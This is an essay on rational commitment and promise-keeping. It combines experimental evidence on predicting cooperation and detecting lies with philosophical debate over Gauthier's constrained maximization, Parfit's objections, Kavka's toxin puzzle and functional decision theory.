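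Some television game shows end with a prisoner's dilemma played for far more money than laboratory experiments can offer. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed people one of these games and asked how likely each player was to cooperate, before and after the players talked. Observers' estimates averaged only seven percentage points higher for players who went on to cooperate than for those who did not. Observers rightly expected more cooperation from women and from players who volunteered a promise. They could also tell true answers from false ones when the host asked players directly about their intentions.

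The wording of a promise also helps predict whether someone will cooperate. In the British show *Golden Balls*, two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, he takes it all, and if both steal, they get nothing. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classified finalists' statements before the choice as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional, "I'll split if you do" is conditional, and "I'm not the sort of person who steals" is implicit. Players who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate.

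The researchers' explanation is that defectors dislike lying outright, so they prefer words they can later interpret as true. The driver in the desert should therefore ask the hitchhiker for a plain promise to pay $1,000 and be suspicious if he answers with a remark about his character.

The finalists themselves seem to have benefited little from such clues. He and colleagues note that in two studies of game shows, defectors were about as likely as cooperators to face a cooperator, even though the players had talked freely. Partners' choices matched much more closely in Amsterdam, perhaps because game-show finalists, who want a large jackpot, work harder to seem honest.

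### Lies and faces

People are generally poor at spotting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from more than 24,000 judges, who classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The judges recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Many of the liars were students with little to gain or lose, and the judges often couldn't question them, so a driver who can ask any question she likes might do better.

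People can tell even less from faces alone. Looking at each other for ten seconds did not detectably help the players in Amsterdam recognise who would cooperate. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues reported in 2013 that people could judge trustworthiness slightly better than chance from photographs cropped to the face, but not from ordinary portraits that included hair and clothing. If the finding is right, the extra detail misled people, and a driver always sees it too.

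Liars tend to overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. In a 1998 experiment by Gilovich and two colleagues, liars expected about half of their listeners to identify them, but only about a quarter did. The psychologists called this mistake the illusion of transparency, and also found it in people who tried to hide their disgust at an unpleasant drink.

This illusion could lead people to cooperate when accurate beliefs would lead them to defect. By Capraro and Halpern's condition, a player who is 80% sure that the other will cooperate needs to believe, in order to cooperate himself, that a change of mind would be noticed at least 63% of the time. Among Frank's students, cooperators had an 89% chance of passing for cooperators and defectors had a 60% chance, which is one third lower. A player who took that third as his chance of being noticed would defect, but one who thought he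 was twice as easy to read as he was would put the chance at about 66% and cooperate.

### Testing Gauthier's condition

Gauthier's condition compares p, the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, with q, the chance that one of them is taken in by a straightforward maximiser. For the payoffs that Frank and the Amsterdam researchers used, constraint pays only if

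p/q > 2 + (1 − s)/s

where s is the share of constrained maximisers. Let H be the chance that a player expects cooperation from a cooperator, and F the chance that she expects it from a defector. Two constrained maximisers cooperate only if each reads the other correctly, so p is H², provided the two readings are independent. A defector takes her in whenever she expects him to cooperate, so q is F.

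| Basis of the judgement | H | F | p/q | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's students | 89% | 60% | 1.33 | 2.36 |
| All six experiments, if F is 60% | 77% | 60% | 0.98 | 2.36 |
| Trusting whoever promises, in Amsterdam | 95% | 41% | 2.18 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary lie detection, half the people honest | 61% | 53% | 0.70 | 3.00 |

The second row uses the share of cooperators among Frank's students. Every row fails, though the third comes close. The others would still fail if people recognised honest people better, because p can't exceed 1 and q is above one half, which keeps the ratio below 2. Frank's students would have had to trust defectors much less while still trusting cooperators as much.

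In Franssen's version, which also counts occasions when one constrained maximiser wrongly distrusts another, constrained maximisers earn $1.50 on average and straightforward ones $1.88 if they predict each other as accurately as Frank's students did. If they use the promise rule from Amsterdam, both earn about $1.63, with averages less than a tenth of a cent apart. But if just two of the ten defectors who kept quiet had made a promise instead, straightforward maximisers would earn $1.82 and constrained ones $1.61.

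The exercise treats everyone who cooperated as a constrained maximiser and everyone who defected as a straightforward one. That can't be quite right, because a constrained maximiser who distrusts her partner also defects, and some people cooperate with anybody. The exercise also assumes that players act on their predictions, which is more realistic, since 87% of the guesses in Manson's experiment matched what the guesser had done. The players' readings of each other may not be independent either, because a conversation that goes well can reassure both people at once. If both readings always succeeded or failed together, p would equal H, and the ratio for Frank's students would rise only to 1.49, at which the promise rule would just reach its threshold.

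The payoffs matter more than any of these assumptions. In these games, cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $2. If cooperating gave the other player more than about $3.75, constrained maximisers as accurate as Frank's students would earn more than straightforward ones. People therefore seem translucent enough to make honesty profitable when a small sacrifice does somebody else a lot of good, but not when the sacrifice is half as large as the benefit.

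The hitchhiker's bargain is a profitable one. A driver as accurate as Frank's students would pick up 89% of the travellers who would pay and 60% of those who wouldn't. With a fare of $1,000, an honest traveller could expect about $890,000 and a cheat about $596,000. The honest traveller would do better on average until the fare reached roughly $330,000. If the driver had only the accuracy of ordinary lie detection, that fare limit would be about $131,000.

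A driver at the roadside has less than half an hour to judge a traveller, and every traveller who wants to live will promise to pay, so she may judge less accurately than the participants in either study did. But at a fare of $1,000, she only has to be 0.1% more likely to pick up an honest traveller than a cheat. The 206 guesses in Manson's study were too few to reveal a difference that small, so a driver who did no better than those students might still be accurate enough.

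## Whether to keep a promise once it has been believed

Suppose the driver reads the hitchhiker correctly and takes him to the city. He is now at the cash machine, she can no longer leave him in the desert, and nobody will find out if he leaves without paying. Should he give her the $1,000?

Three claims about him are easy to confuse:

- It was rational for him to become the kind of person who pays.
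- It is rational for him to pay now.
- He will in fact pay.

The driver needs only the last of these to be true. She gets her money whether the traveller pays because he has reasoned well or because a hypnotist has left him no choice. The earlier calculations support the claim about becoming honest, since an honest traveller does better than a cheat if the driver predicts even slightly better than chance. Once he is safe, neither CDT nor EDT gives him a reason to pay. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and it isn't evidence of one, because he already knows he is safe.

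### Gauthier's step from disposition to act

Gauthier tried to get from the claim about becoming honest to the claim about paying. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent aims to make his own life go as well as possible.
2. Other people can often tell who would break a promise when it paid, and they refuse to deal with such people. An agent's life therefore goes better if he is trustworthy.
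3. So it is rational to be trustworthy.
4. An act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is rational to have.
5. So it is rational to keep a promise, even when the agent knows that breaking it would be better for him.

Parfit grants the first three steps for the sake of argument. He points out that the ordinary theory of self-interest also implies that an agent should become trustworthy if he can, because becoming trustworthy is itself an act that benefits him. The two theories differ only on step 4.

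### The man who ignored threats

Parfit tests step 4 with two people on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to set it off, hoping to make the other his slave. The other man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages it. Threatening him is now pointless, and the bomber can see that. But in a lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. By step 4, the man should ignore the threat, even though he will die.

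Gauthier at first accepted this, writing "We are unmoved". He later held that an agent needn't stick to a disposition once he knows that acquiring it has made his life worse. Parfit then changes the story so that, without this disposition, the man would have obeyed an earlier order that would have killed him. Acquiring it has therefore lengthened his life, even if he dies today. A rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so handing over the coconut would no longer lead to slavery. Under Gauthier's amended rule, the man should still refuse.

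Gauthier could instead require that the disposition still be useful when the agent acts. That would save the man on the island, but it would also excuse the hitchhiker from paying, because his honesty, though very useful to him at the roadside, only costs him money once he reaches the cash machine.

| Acting on a disposition is rational if | Man on the island | Hitchhiker in the city |
|---|---|---|
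| He had good reason to acquire it | Refuses and dies | Pays |
| Acquiring it has made his life better on the whole | Refuses and dies | Pays |
| Having it makes his life better now | Hands over the coconut | Keeps the money |

None of these rules tells the hitchhiker to pay and the man on the island to give up his coconut.

Parfit's other main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats won't work. While he is insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning achieves nothing, since the robber already knows about the drug. But it results from a disposition that is useful at that moment, so it counts as rational under even the strictest rule in the table.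 Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally.

Gauthier also argues that people do better if they believe his theory. Parfit answers that a useful belief can be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, they would benefit from believing this, but it wouldn't be true.

The manuscript example seems to refute step 4 as a general rule. It doesn't show that paying the driver is irrational, because the two cases differ in a way that may matter. The driver stopped because she predicted that the hitchhiker would pay, whereas the robber didn't need to predict what the man would do with his manuscripts.

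### Dropping the disposition once it has worked

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) objects that whatever made it rational to acquire the disposition also makes it rational to drop it later. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, he would be $1,000 better off as a cheat. If he can become one at will, a perceptive driver will foresee this and leave him in the desert. If he can't, he pays out of habit or compulsion, which explains his act but doesn't justify it.

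Gauthier might reply that what counts is the disposition that serves the agent best overall. In *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh answers that the best disposition overall also changes. Before the rescue, an honest disposition is best from then on, but after it, a disposition to cheat is. If the disposition has to be irrevocable to convince anyone, then under Gauthier's principle the agent should first acquire a disposition he can't get rid of, and then get rid of it.

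MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change what he wants. If the hitchhiker comes to care about keeping his word more than he cares about $1,000, paying is the best act by the ordinary standard, and he does it freely. He also has no reason to change back, because he would then break his word, which he now doesn't want to do.

Sobel rejects Gauthier and MacIntosh's idea that a disposition or preference is rational because it is useful to have. Someone might be sure that only people who don't want wealth get it. He would gain by losing his desire for wealth, but the desire could still be rational. For Sobel, a preference is rational if it would survive ideally thorough reflection on the thing preferred, leaving aside the effects of having the preference. A wish to keep one's word might pass this test if the person values honesty for its own sake, but its usefulness in getting him out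 of the desert wouldn't count.

### Gauthier's later view

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, compares whole courses of action. In his version of Hume's example of two farmers, the one whose corn ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he won't meet anyone from the area again. This farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so he will get help with his harvest only if he sincerely assures the neighbour that he will return it.

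The best outcome for him would be to give a sincere assurance and then not honour it. This could happen, but he can't plan it, because an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere. The best plan he can choose is to get help and then help in return. Gauthier concludes that he should carry out this plan as long as doing so leaves him better off than if he had never made the commitment. The hitchhiker meets this condition, since without his promise he would be dead.

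Gauthier's deeper argument is that we should judge whether a way of deliberating is rational by the acts it makes possible as well as by the acts it selects. A farmer who considers only the future consequences of each act can't give the assurance, so his way of deliberating defeats his own aim. Gauthier sees no reason to call it rational when another way would serve that aim better.

This avoids calling it rational to burn the manuscripts, because the man never chose a plan that included burning them. But it may not help the man on the island. If his commitment to ignoring threats once saved his life, he is better off for having made it, even if he now dies.

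### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that separates intending from acting. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, the money will be in your bank account by ten in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind.

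Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000:

| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You didn't intend to | −$10,000 | $0 |

As in Newcomb's problem, one act is better in both rows, but most of the money depends on which row you are in. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

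1. Whether you have the money tomorrow morning doesn't depend on what you do tomorrow afternoon.
2. So tomorrow afternoon you will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and you will have a good reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something that you believe you will have no good reason to do and a good reason not to do.
5. So you can't form the intention, and you won't get the million.

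A causal reasoner fails because he foresees that he will change his mind and so never decides to drink. Planning to intend now and reconsider after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka compares intentions to beliefs. Nobody can believe that the moon is made of cheese just because someone offers a prize for believing it, and an intention likewise depends on reasons for the act itself.

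Kavka rules out the easy solutions. The contract forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. You also learn that earlier winners drank the toxin less often than losers did (or that nobody has had the offer before), so drinking isn't evidence that you have won.

The scanner only has to detect an intention that already exists, while the driver has the harder task of predicting an act. If a person sincerely intended to drink the toxin and then changed his mind, he would keep the million, and the scanner's reading would still have been correct. If the hitchhiker sincerely intended to pay and then changed his mind, the driver's prediction would have been wrong. A thoughtless person might therefore do best with the billionaire, because he could sincerely intend to drink and realize only after collecting the money that he doesn't have to.

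Gauthier would drink, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He imagines you proving your intention by letting someone tie you to a couch overnight, with a tube that will release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. For a million dollars, this would be worth the discomfort. Deciding to drink would earn the same money without the night on the couch, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too.

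But the man on the couch doesn't need a reason to drink in the morning, because he has no choice. The example shows that being able to make up your mind would be useful, which nobody denies. Levy makes a similar objection to the whole argument. Intending to drink and then drinking is a better course than doing neither, but it doesn't follow that drinking is better than not drinking once the money is in the bank. Gauthier judges each course by comparing its outcome with the alternative's, and by that standard drinking the toxin is a mistake, so a plan can be rational even though it contains an irrational act.

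Gauthier's view has another difficulty if the scanner sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose you intend to drink but the scanner misses it, so you aren't paid. Drinking would now leave you worse off than if you had never formed the intention, so by Gauthier's test you shouldn't drink. If you can foresee this, you can intend at most to drink if the billionaire pays, which isn't quite what he asked for. The hitchhiker doesn't have this problem, because he promises to pay only if the driver rescues him.

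Philosophers still disagree about the toxin puzzle. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier's answer and questions the lessons Kavka drew. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that the hard part is saying exactly which limits on intention the puzzle reveals.

### Ways to become someone who pays

An agent might get around the problem in four ways. Two changes to the hitchhiker's story help compare them. In one, the driver's predictions about travellers are right only 60% of the time. In the other, she finds the traveller unconscious, reads his diary, works out that he would pay anyone who saved his life, and drives him to the city. When he wakes up there, she asks him for $1,000. He has promised nothing and has never thought about such a case.

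| | Driver right 60% of the time | Traveller who was unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Binding himself in advance | Pays off unless the bond is very expensive | Impossible |
| Resolute choice | Pays off | He has no plan to carry out |
| Wanting to keep his word | Pays off | Doesn't apply, since he gave no promise |
| FDT | Pays off if she models his reasoning | Recommends paying, on the same condition |

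**Binding himself in advance** means arranging a penalty that makes paying the better act when the time comes. He might leave a valuable watch with the driver as security, much as three pairs of players in Amsterdam swapped identity cards. At 60% accuracy, someone who will pay can expect $599,400 and someone who won't can expect $400,000, so he should accept any bond that costs less than $199,400 to set up. At 51%, the limit is $19,490. If the driver can see the bond, she hardly needs to judge his character. CDT recommends a bond as long as it can still influence the prediction, but the bond is useless once the prediction is complete. A CDT agent who hears about Newcomb's boxes before the predictor examines him will therefore bind himself to take one box, but he will refuse to bind himself an hour after the examination.

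Resolute choice needs no outside penalty. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, holds that a rational agent can adopt the best plan and then prefer to carry out its steps because they are part of that plan. Such an agent never acts against his preferences among the acts open to him, but he doesn't rank those acts solely by their separate outcomes, so giving $1,000 to the driver who saved him is not the same to him as giving it to a stranger. People can choose this way, but it is difficult to explain why the plan should still matter after it has worked. Parfit raises the same difficulty with Gauthier when he asks why someone whose threat has failed should stay faithful to it.

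MacIntosh's solution, a changed preference, is the simplest answer to that question, because the hitchhiker then pays out of a wish to keep his promise. Most honest people probably work in much the same way. But few people can acquire such a preference at the roadside, so it mainly helps those who were brought up with it. It doesn't win the toxin prize either, because Kavka's contract rules out every promise except one to yourself. Levy argues that such a promise creates at most a practical obligation, which the prospect of a day's pain outweighs. The unconscious traveller has made no promise to keep, but a wish to repay people who have helped him would lead him to pay.

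FDT doesn't require the agent to have done anything beforehand. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker compares paying and not paying as if he were still in the desert, so he pays even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. The traveller who was unconscious reasons the same way, provided that the driver used his diary to work out how he thinks.

FDT also avoids step 4 of Gauthier's argument. It doesn't imply that burning the manuscripts is rational, because the robber's decision didn't depend on any forecast of that act. Parfit could still say that FDT only describes a useful kind of agent to be. The hitchhiker knows he is in the city, so he would have to suppose something he knows is false to think that refusing would have left him in the desert. FDT therefore gives the best account of why someone who never prepared might pay, but it will convince only people who already accept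 that the past forecast should vary with the choice.

### Threats and promises to do harm

An agent can also gain when others predict that he will carry out a threat. In the 1980s Gauthier argued that when an intention to retaliate deters a nuclear attack, it is rational to form the intention and to act on it if deterrence fails. David Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that the retaliation would be. Parfit sides with Lewis, on the grounds that the intention alone is enough for the policy to succeed. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein makes a similar distinction in ethics, arguing that a commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation even when it would be wrong to carry it out.

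Gauthier later distinguished promises from threats. The hitchhiker pays after his promise has worked, and even after paying he is better off than if he had never made it. Someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails, and doing so leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. As MacIntosh summarizes this later view, a rational agent should neither form such an intention nor carry it out. He therefore can't make a sincere threat, however much he would gain by it. He could solve this by coming to want revenge for its own sake, but that is a much more dangerous preference than wanting to keep his word.

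For the person who receives the threat, being predictable pays only if the predictor is very good. Suppose a blackmailer demands c and will otherwise cause a loss of L. He threatens only people he expects to pay, and he reads people correctly with probability R. Someone who always refuses loses L when the blackmailer misjudges him, and someone who always pays loses c when the blackmailer judges him correctly. Refusing is better when (1 − R) × L is less than R × c, which means

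R > L/(L + c)

If L is $1,000,000 and c is $1,000, R must exceed 99.9%, whereas the threshold for paying the driver was 50.025% with the same amounts. The thresholds differ because an honest traveller risks $1,000 to gain a million, while a person who refuses blackmail risks a million to save $1,000. So an agent can consistently keep promises to drivers who are poor judges of character and also give in to most blackmailers. But the bomber on Parfit's island reads the other man almost perfectly, so FDT probably implies that the man should refuse and die, a view Gauthier once held.

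Now suppose the driver wants the hitchhiker to burn down a rival's shop instead of paying her. His promise still saves his life, and keeping it still leaves him better off than dying. All the arguments for paying therefore apply, with his aversion to committing arson in place of the fare. If he minds it as much as losing $600,000, he is better off on average being the kind of person who would do it, provided the driver is right more than 71% of the time. If he minds it as much as dying, no accuracy is high enough. The calculation includes the harm to the shopkeeper only if the hitchhiker cares about it, and Gauthier says explicitly that his essay is about rationality and not morality.

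Most people think that a promise to commit a crime isn't binding. A traveller who agrees is in the same position as Kavka's chooser, because he can't sincerely promise to do what he knows he will refuse to do. A driver who judged character perfectly would leave him in the desert, while one who is right 60% of the time would pick him up four times out of ten.
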